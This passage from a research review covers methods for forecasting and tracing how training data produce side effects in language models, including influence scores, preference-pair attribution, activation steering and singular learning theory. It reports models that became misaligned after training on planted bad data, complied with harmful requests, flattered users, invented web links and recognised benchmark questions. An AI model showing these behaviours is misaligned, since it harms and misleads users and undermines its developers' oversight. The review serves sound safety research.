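For x, they used the fine-tuned model's replies that a judge had rated most evil. For the revenge reply, the most influential groups were now about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Those topics look more relevant, but testing whether the scores predict behaviour better requires retraining.

Kowal and colleagues ran that test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were ordinary and harmless. A language model rated the retrained models' replies for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring training examples substantially lowered this rating in every setting. For Qwen, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

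Training on only the most influential examples had the opposite effect. The full insecure-code dataset barely affected Qwen, with an evil rating of about 1, but training on a high-influence subset raised the rating to about 10. Influence scores from a barely misaligned model could therefore be used to find data that made it considerably worse.

### Cheaper scores and where they fail

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplified it in stages. They first dropped the inverse Hessian, as gradient similarity does. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, and let gₘ be the gradient of example m's loss with respect to its own activations. By the chain rule, the score is then

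−vᵀ J(x) J(xₘ)ᵀ gₘ

They next replaced J(x)J(xₘ)ᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −v·gₘ. The vector −gₘ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. As a stand-in for it, they took the difference between the activations on the training response yₘ and those on the response y′ₘ that the model itself gives to the same prompt:

Projection Difference = v·[a(xₘ, yₘ) − a(xₘ, y′ₘ)]

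Leaving out the model's own response saves the time needed to generate it:

Vector Filter = v·a(xₘ, yₘ)

Other researchers had already used Projection Difference with persona vectors, and the derivation connects it to influence functions. But the derivation does not bound the error at any step, and one step discards the test text x. Evidence for the scores that need less compute therefore has to come from retraining.

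| Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the Vector Filter and almost two weeks with Concept Influence. The times for the two gradient-based methods do not include computing the inverse Hessian.

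For Qwen's evil rating, the scores that need little compute beat ordinary influence functions on extreme opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour the researchers were trying to predict. They did poorly on the maths problems. In one wrong solution, a girl who is $5 short of the price of a wallet can buy it anyway because most shops would let her. Nothing in this answer resembles evil, and the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples in such data. Projection Difference did better, probably because it compares the wrong solution with the model's own, but it was still less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

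A developer most needs a forecast when the training data look unlike the behaviour they cause. Kowal and colleagues recommend the gradient-based scores for those cases, and the ones that need less compute for data that closely match the behaviour.

The Vector Filter did best in a test on OpenAssistant Conversations, a real dataset of chats, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English chats raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of chats that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 with an evil rating of 0.8. The lower evil rating may come partly from using less data, since the rating generally rose with the amount of training.

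### Reading the data instead

WildGuard uses only the text, not information about the model being trained. Its poor results on the career dataset might mean that it can't judge career advice. To check, Paulo and colleagues trained models on an equal mix of bad and good advice and used the AUC to measure how well each method separated the two. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. It was 0.9998 for WildGuard and 0.917 for EK-FAC.

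WildGuard also became a useful filter, because the data now included good advice that it could keep. Still, removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing the fifth that WildGuard ranked highest, even though WildGuard removed more of the bad advice.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Five bad training examples, A to E, add 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 percentage points to the rate of harmful replies, and five good ones, F to J, add nothing. Suppose these effects simply add up.

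| | Harm classifier | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, highest first | C, E, A, D, B, F, G, H, I, J | A, B, C, F, D, G, E, H, I, J |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Reduction from deleting the top two | 3 points | 9 points |
| Reduction from deleting the top five | 13 points | 12 points |

The classifier ranks every bad example above every good one, so its AUC is perfect. But the AUC doesn't measure how the bad examples are ordered among themselves, and that order determines what a small deletion achieves. Deleting a fifth of the real mixture removes at most two-fifths of the bad advice, so it helps to remove the most damaging part. EK-FAC's errors also did little harm, because 96% of the examples at the two ends of its ranking were of the right kind.

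A language model that reads the data can do better than attribution when the deletion is large enough to remove all the bad examples. In one such test by Rosser and Lee, the language model far outperformed EK-FAC. A developer who can recognise and delete all the bad data has little need for attribution.

However, how harmful a text looks does not reliably predict how a model trained on it will behave. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which a harm classifier would have found nothing to delete, and 5.88% of the model's coherent replies were misaligned. Conversely, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model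 wrote from the same material did. The format or the machine-written phrasing therefore seems to matter.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of format more directly. They turned bad medical advice into code with the same content, and insecure code into advice. Across their models and datasets, the code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions.

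### Before the first training run

Paulo and colleagues computed their scores from a model that was already misaligned. They used its replies to define f and took the gradients at its fine-tuned weights. A developer who followed their procedure would have to fine-tune a model and notice the harm before finding out which examples to remove. The scores predicted the order and direction of the changes in later training runs, but they did not predict that the first run would produce misalignment.

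Such a warning would be valuable because the outcome varies. All 11 models that Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned became more misaligned, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In those experiments, models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases. A forecast would therefore have to account for the model and the length of training as well as the data.

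In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients contain a usable signal before fine-tuning. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and compared each example's gradient with those of harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful replies than a random secure example's was. Chance is 0.5.

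| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

Before fine-tuning, the gradients showed almost no link between insecure code and the harmful replies. A signal appeared after fine-tuning, but it is hard to interpret because the models had by then trained on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, which could itself make the gradients differ. The signal also varied by model. The fine-tuned Mistral still scored 0.832 with harmful replies from the fine-tuned Qwen, but Qwen scored only 0.247 with Mistral's replies, which means it usually ranked secure code as more harmful.

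Projection Difference and the Vector Filter use only the original model, so a developer can compute them before fine-tuning. But the developer must already suspect a particular trait, such as evil, and the scores rank the examples without estimating how often the fine-tuned model will misbehave.

A model's activations before fine-tuning can also help predict which prompts will draw harmful replies afterwards. Li, Dai and colleagues ran each original model on 822 prompts from real users and measured how far its activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned models gave more evil replies to closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before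 fine-tuning could predict how aligned the replies to particular prompts would be afterwards.

The −0.73 correlation overstates how well a single reply could be forecast. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also picked the layer with the strongest correlation after seeing the outcomes, although many other layers showed the same pattern. On the three datasets of bad advice, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, so they may simply have left more room for a harmful reply.

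Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens or paraphrasing a question could change how evil the replies were, but the correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07. The researchers got correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 by fitting a direction in the original model's activations to the evil ratings. But those ratings came from the fine-tuned model's replies, so this forecast too was possible only after the model had become misaligned.

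## Forecasting the side effects of ordinary post-training data

In the experiments on bad advice, researchers planted the harmful data and knew what kind of harm to look for. Developers have neither advantage with their own post-training data, the examples they use to fine-tune a model after pretraining. They chose these examples to improve the model, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them, covering many subjects. A forecaster has to predict side effects that nobody intended and perhaps nobody thought to test for.

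### What preference training rewards

Preference training is a common source of such side effects. Each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a model π₀ that can already follow instructions and trains a copy of it, π, on the loss

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

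where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The constant β controls how strongly training holds π close to π₀.

Nothing in this loss records why anyone preferred a response. If the preferred responses are more accurate but also contain more bold text, the model can lower its loss by learning either habit. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, work from the interpretability company Goodfire, start from a known formula for the ideal result of training on a reward r:

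π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each concept multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. Suppose β is 0.1, accuracy adds 0.1 to the reward and bold text adds 0.05. Then accuracy makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives, bold text makes it 1.6 times as likely, and the two together make it 4.5 times as likely. A forecaster who could work out these contributions from the data would know the side effects before training. The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, but in practice they often aren't.

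### Tracing a compliance failure to its preference pairs

To build OLMo 2's preference data, its developers collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The best response became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri traced the compliance failure described earlier to this data. After preference training, OLMo 2 usually still refused to suggest something harmful to yell at one's parents, but it sometimes complied if the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Before preference training, it almost always refused with or without that phrase.

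Their method compares the change in behaviour with the change that each training pair encourages. For a prompt on which the behaviour changed, they take a harmful response from the model after preference training and a harmless one from the model before it. They run both responses through the earlier model, average its activations over each response, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The mean of these differences over 150 prompts is the behaviour vector, v. Each training pair gets a vector of its own, u, which is the average activation on the preferred response minus that on the rejected one. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

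score = v·u / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed. Kowal and colleagues' Projection Difference is similar but compares the training response with the model's own response instead of a rejected one.

Xiao and Aranguri tested the behaviour vector by adding it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with 29% of harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, up from 0%. Its replies to harmful requests without such an instruction hardly changed.

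The highest-scoring pairs were mostly harmful requests where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. This suggested either deleting the pairs or swapping their labels so that the refusal became the preferred response. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after the researchers changed 30,000 pairs and retrained the model. With no change, the rate was 7.63%.

| How the pairs were chosen | Deleted | Labels swapped |
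|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Activation differences | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradient similarity | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Language-model judge of toxicity | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Deleting the pairs chosen by activation differences cut the rate by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%, although swapping labels at random also cut it by 35%. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, regardless of how the pairs were chosen, whereas deletion did no measurable damage. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

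The experiment covers one behaviour in one family of models, and the behaviour vector requires responses from a model that already shows the behaviour. But Xiao and Aranguri found the failure without looking for it, by grouping similar prompts and pairs. From the same groups, they also found that the model had learned to bold section titles and to give longer replies to short greetings.

### Predicting what preference training will strengthen

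Bhalla and colleagues tried to forecast side effects before preference training. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for OLMo 3.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. This is a second network that describes each activation vector using a small number of features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as religious texts or a phrase common in refusals. They then grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters.

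A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the response's tokens. For each preference pair, a feature scores 1 if it is present only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average over its features. For example, if four of a cluster's ten features are present only in the preferred response and one only in the rejected response, the cluster scores 0.3. If a cluster's scores are mostly positive across the dataset, the method predicts that preference training will strengthen it.

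To find the responsible data, they sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the features in both responses, ignoring which response was preferred. They then compare a cluster's average score inside each group with its average outside. This removes general tendencies, such as longer preferred responses activating more features of every kind. They keep only differences with the same sign in both halves of the data.

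The researchers gave the same prompts to the models from before and after preference training and measured how much the activity of each cluster had changed. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 with the actual changes, so a straight line based on the predictions accounts for 90% of the variation in those changes. A second version of the method predicts changes on particular kinds of prompt, such as speculative physics questions, with an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt each make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may be too brief to have a noticeable effect.

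The R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence for forecasting OOD behaviour than it sounds, because the test prompts came from Dolci itself. The same autoencoder also supplied both the predictions and the measurements, which were of changes in its own features. R² depends most on the clusters with the largest changes, so a method could score well by predicting large changes in style while missing small changes that matter more.

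The paper also doesn't compare this result with any rival predictor, such as the obvious one of a language model that reads a sample of pairs and describes what distinguishes the preferred responses. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, its announcement of the research, Goodfire argues that a language model used this way has to guess what the trained model will learn, while the new method measures it directly. Goodfire gives no figures there to support this, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it has built the method into Silico, the platform it markets to model developers.

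The method's predictions about particular behaviours are closer to the forecasts a developer needs. It found groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction. Standard safety tests then confirmed that preference training had made the model more willing to comply with such requests. On narrower kinds of prompt, it flagged four further habits:

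- flattering users who propose dubious physics
- writing questionable fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects

All four became more common after training, and almost none of the added links worked because the model had invented them. The researchers picked these cases from a long list because they were striking, so the 0.58 is a better guide to how often such predictions succeed.

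Some of these habits would have been very hard to find by ordinary testing. One group of pairs rewarded stories in which characters sit in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) contrasts this with compliance with harmful requests, which researchers already knew to test for. The flattery was also easy to miss. Goodfire had expected it to increase generally, but its broad tests showed almost no change. The increase appeared only on certain kinds of questions, such as pseudo-profound ones about physics.

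Knowing about a side effect did not always allow the researchers to prevent it. Their most reliable method, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept during training:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here, s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the general improvement from preference training. For the four narrower habits, the best available fix reduced the average rate, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. When used to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis.

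Goodfire also cites a test in which researchers altered 5% of the data so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated prompts, and several interventions greatly reduced these mentions. However, the paper describes building the goblin detector from examples written for that purpose, so the test is better evidence that the interventions work than that the method can discover an unknown problem.

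### Simulating the effect of a dataset

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a forecasting method that needs neither preference pairs nor a dictionary of features. The paper studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers may start naming the panda as its favourite animal. People and language models that read such data find nothing objectionable in them.

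Their method imitates training by adding an average of the data to the model's activations. They run the original model on n training examples and record its activations at the last token of each, a(xᵢ). They average these into a single vector for each layer:

h = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ)

When the model answers a test question, they add this vector, multiplied by a constant α, to its activations at every layer. If the altered model names the panda more often, they predict that the fine-tuned model will too. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B.

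| Preference in the data | Rate before fine-tuning | Forecast | Rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but badly underestimated the change, and the New York forecast was completely wrong. On average, the forecasts missed by 40.5 percentage points, while always predicting no change would have missed by 46. The method beat a keyword search and GPT-4o reading the data on three of the four datasets, but both were weak baselines because they predicted a rate of zero every time.

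The researchers also chose α in a way that a real forecaster could not, by trying values between 0 and 8 and reporting the best result. The choice matters because h is an average, so only α can represent how many examples the developer will use and how long training will last. If α is too large, the model produces repetitive nonsense.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on four datasets unrelated to pandas or politicians. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

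| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | Rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Harmless instructions with safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The forecasts were right that every rate would rise, but they ranked the datasets in roughly reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and would have misled a developer choosing between them. The method took about 450 seconds on one GPU for Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took between 1,700 and 2,500 seconds. It saves so little time that a developer could often fine-tune the model and measure the rates directly.

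### Behaviours that deletion doesn't remove

Rosser and Lee expected to be able to remove ordinary habits from a model by deleting the examples that taught them, but were surprised that they mostly couldn't. They started with the version of OLMo 3 7B produced by mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. To save compute, they used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for OLMo 3's reasoning model.

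They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using several methods, including EK-FAC and a method that compared changes in activations, much as Xiao and Aranguri did. Another method used a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the model's activations on responses showing the behaviour from those on responses showing its opposite. They also had a language model read every example and judge whether it could encourage the behaviour, even indirectly.

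They deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. Only refusal fell clearly more than it did after random deletion. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a model that had failed to learn how to act as an assistant and scored like the original model on all the other behaviours too.

The result for feelings is particularly odd. Fifty examples (about 0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", and about 300 contain "feeling". Deleting 2,500 examples could have removed all of these, yet the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid just as often as before.

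The same methods worked much better on planted data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete, and measured emergent misalignment after retraining.

| Method of deletion | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
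| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge did best because it found nearly all the financial advice. EK-FAC deleted more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so it apparently chose poorly among the bad examples. Choosing among bad examples had been EK-FAC's strength in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. The table gives only one rate for each method, so noise between training runs may explain part of the difference.

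This test shows that the methods can find a distinct block of bad data when one exists, since only half of the mixture caused the misalignment. The failures on the ordinary dataset could therefore mean that no small group of examples causes those behaviours, in which case a better ranking wouldn't help.

### Spread through the data or already in the model

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over all the data. Or the model may already have learned an assistant character with these behaviours during mid-training, and fine-tuning on almost any conversation may bring that character out.

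When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, all the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though bold text and comments about feelings were less common than with the full dataset. This is their main evidence against the idea that a small group of training examples is responsible. They also deleted increasing amounts of the data that the judge linked to presenting both sides, and the behaviour declined at the same rate as when they deleted data at random.

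Both explanations fit these results. Coding answers might contain faint traces of the whole character of the assistant that wrote them, or they might only prompt the model to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning on coding answers written by people could distinguish the two, because those answers shouldn't contain another assistant's habits.

Several other tests suggest that most of the behaviours were present before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training data included an earlier set of assistant conversations, from which its developers later drew some of the fine-tuning data. The mid-trained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, which made its habits hard to see. When the researchers started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared.

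The researchers also repeated the work with a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. It almost never gave a usable answer, and needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Deleting data then worked somewhat better, especially for comments about feelings, and training on coding problems alone reproduced the behaviours less fully. Both results would be expected if mid-training supplies a ready-made character and a model without it has to learn more from the fine-tuning examples.

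But a ready-made character doesn't explain everything. Neither the "Okay" nor the restriction to usable answers closed the gap for refusal, bold text or comments about feelings. The researchers also cut off a fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue them. The results again suggested that fine-tuning had taught refusal and comments about feelings. If so, deleting the right data should have reduced the comments about feelings, but it didn't. Stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Weak signals spread over many examples could explain the comments about feelings, but it is hard to see how a model could learn bold text from data that contains none.

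Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem in preference training. They deleted pairs that rewarded questionable fan fiction, but training still increased the model's tendency to write it. They found many more such stories in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the model probably knew the genre already, and other pairs may have encouraged it indirectly. Their model was also highly sycophantic before preference training, and even heavy penalties only returned its sycophancy to about that level.

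Refusal, unlike the other behaviours, seems to depend on particular examples. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone didn't increase it, but adding back the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest did. Harmful compliance is also the behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri changed by editing data, and one that Bhalla and colleagues could repair. The successes with real post-training data therefore come largely from one kind of behaviour, so they give little reason for optimism about the others.

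Rosser and Lee's experiment was small, and their fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. The models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse at acting as assistants. This makes it harder to tell whether deletion affected that behaviour specifically, so a full-scale training run might give different results.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

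Developers often fine-tune a student model on a teacher model's responses, which is called distillation. The student can then inherit traits that the developers didn't want to copy. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers why removing the responses that visibly show such a trait may not prevent this. Its hypotheses resemble Rosser and Lee's.

One hypothesis is that the student's pretraining text already described the teacher's character. If the assistant identifies itself as Gemini in the fine-tuning examples, the student would then adopt all the traits it associates with Gemini, including ones absent from the fine-tuning data. Another hypothesis is that the student infers the trait from the remaining responses, because an assistant that writes this way would probably have the trait. Removing statements of identity might help if the first hypothesis is right, but not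 if the student infers the trait from ordinary responses, which are the reason for using the teacher.

Outside researchers can study this without access to a leading laboratory's training data. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a set-up that starts by generating responses from an open teacher model with a known trait, such as Gemma 3 27B, whose responses express negative emotions unusually often. Because the trait is known in advance, researchers can check whether a filter or an attribution method would have predicted its transfer.

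### Groups and regions instead of single examples

If a behaviour depends on weak signals from many examples, a forecaster may learn very little from scoring each example separately. Work on image generators suggests that this becomes more likely as datasets grow. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes experiments by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who call the effect attribution decay.

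Dai and Gifford avoided repeated retraining by building each image generator from many smaller components, each trained on a different part of the data. To find out what the generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every component trained on it. The image never influenced the remaining components, so the result is exact for this type of generator, whereas an influence function would only estimate it.

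For each generated picture, they repeated this for every piece of training data and recorded the largest change in the result, which they call the counterfactual radius. They trained 24 of these generators on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as the dataset grew, following an inverse power law. If the exponent were one half, for example, a hundred times as much data would shrink the radius to a tenth.

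The decay could have been an artefact of the unusual design, so the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale and found the same decay. It also persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single image, which rules out the explanation that one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. The generated pictures were about as good as those from conventional generators trained on the same data.

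Gifford suggests that outputs of this kind have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data. This is true in the sense that removing one piece would barely change them, but many similar images could still have a large effect together, as near-duplicate training examples can. It is an open question whether the same decay occurs in language models. Xiao and Aranguri's results show that 30,000 pairs out of 378,341 can still matter a great deal, but they don't measure the effect of any one pair.

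A natural response is to score groups of training examples. *GUDA* does this for image generators, where a group might be all the pictures in one artistic style. It briefly trains the finished model further to unlearn the group, which takes less computing than retraining without it.

Xiao and Aranguri found that removing data in groups can also work for preference data. They checked which of the 20 source models had written an unusually large share of the preferred responses in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. Deleting all the data from the four most over-represented models and retraining reduced the rate of harmful answers from 7.63% to 2.33%. When they instead scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 individual behaviour vectors, this method identified a different set of four models, and deleting their data reduced the rate to 1.17%. This was lower than any result from changing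 individual pairs, and the score on school mathematics did not fall. They didn't report a test that deleted four source models at random, so some of the improvement may have come from removing so much data.

For pretraining, a forecaster may only be able to identify the kind of text that contributes to a behaviour, not the specific documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* searches for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind emergent misalignment. The models' developers haven't released their pretraining data, so the paper searches a similar public collection. The results can suggest what sort of content shaped those features, but not whether the models were trained on a given document. Confirming the link would require adding or removing such content and repeating part of the pretraining, which would take more compute than the researchers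 had.

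## Singular learning theory: which solution training prefers

Models trained on identical data can behave differently on new inputs, as the 100 copies of BERT did. Attribution scores estimate the effect of changing the data, so they don't predict how the next copy will behave. Singular learning theory is more relevant to that prediction. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian learning, and one of its main results describes which of several solutions the posterior favours.

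### What makes a model singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, different weights always give different output probabilities, and any small change to the weights changes those probabilities at a nonzero rate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

The thermometer model is singular if the two readings always match, because all weights with a + b = 1 then give the same outputs. Neural networks are singular too, since doubling some weights and halving others can leave every output unchanged.

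That freedom exists at every solution, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. In an interview with Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said the theory is interesting because different solutions have different kinds of freedom. Suppose a network has four hidden units but the correct function needs only three. If the fourth unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values. A function that needs all four units doesn't leave this freedom.

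### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's measure of freedom is based on volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. The loss here is the average over the whole source of examples, not just the training sample. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. Some solutions also have a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the version for a single solution, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which counts only the weights near that solution.

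The coefficient is easy to work out for a model with one weight. The table compares two loss functions, w² and w⁴, which both have their minimum at w = 0.

| Tolerance ε | Width of the range where w² < ε | Width of the range where w⁴ < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100, the first range shrinks by a factor of 10, which is 100^½, so λ is ½. The second range shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, which is 100^¼, so λ is ¼. Each halving of the tolerance requires λ more bits of information about the weights, so a solution with a lower λ is simpler in this theory.

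The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, so the Hessian shows no curvature there, even though changing w raises the loss. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the number of directions in which the Hessian shows curvature is at most 2λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The Hessian can therefore miss constraints that the learning coefficient includes.

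In a regular model, each weight adds ½ to the coefficient, for a total of d/2 with d weights. If a model has ten weights but the loss is a sum of only eight squares, the coefficient is 4. The loss of the thermometer model, (a + b − 1)², constrains only one combination of its two weights, so its coefficient is ½ instead of 1. The coefficient can also be much lower than half the number of weights in the loss. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has two weights and a coefficient of ¼.

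The number of weights can therefore be a poor guide to complexity. Lau and colleagues calculated exact coefficients for many randomly generated deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. The deeper networks had more weights but tended to have lower coefficients.

### The free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of exp(−nLₙ(w)) over that region, weighted by the prior, where Lₙ is the loss on n training examples. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Watanabe's formula for a region around a solution w* is

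F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

The first term is the solution's total loss over the n examples. The second is a penalty for how tightly the solution constrains the weights. It arises because the factor exp(−nLₙ) becomes small once the total loss is more than about 1 above its minimum. The weights below that threshold, whose average loss is within about 1/n of its minimum, have a volume of about c(1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log n − log c.

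The formula leaves out a term in log log n and a constant, which includes the effect of the prior. If these are the same for solutions A and B, then

log odds of A over B = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Suppose A and B have equal loss, but A has a coefficient of 10 and B has a coefficient of 12. With 10,000 examples, log n is 9.21, so the formula favours A by 2 × 9.21 = 18.4 nats. A nat is a unit of log odds that uses natural logarithms, and 18.4 nats means odds of 100 million to one.

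Now suppose that B's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. This advantage grows in proportion to n, while A's grows only with log n.

| Examples (n) | B's advantage from lower loss | A's advantage from lower coefficient | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 nats | 13.8 nats | A, by 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 nats | 18.4 nats | A, by 8.4 |
| 20,000 | 20.0 nats | 19.8 nats | B, by 0.2 |
| 50,000 | 50.0 nats | 21.6 nats | B, by 28.4 |

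The more probable solution changes quite sharply from A to B just below 20,000 examples. A is about five times as probable as B at 18,000 examples, and B is about seven times as probable as A at 22,000.

More generally, the formula predicts that the posterior will shift from a simple, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one as data accumulate. Such a jump between kinds of solution can happen in a singular model, whereas the posterior of a regular model only narrows around one best setting of the weights. If two solutions have exactly equal loss, as Nested and Equal-Count can on the bracket data, more data only strengthen the preference for the one with the lower coefficient.

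The omitted constant can move the switching point. If it favoured A by 5 nats in the example, the switch would come at about 25,300 training examples. Murfet told Filan that this constant was not negligible at the dataset sizes his own group used in a toy model.

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset, not the number of training steps. During training, deep linear networks that start from small weights do seem to learn simple approximations first and add complexity in stages, but Murfet called it a big leap to assume that neural networks in general do the same.

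### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

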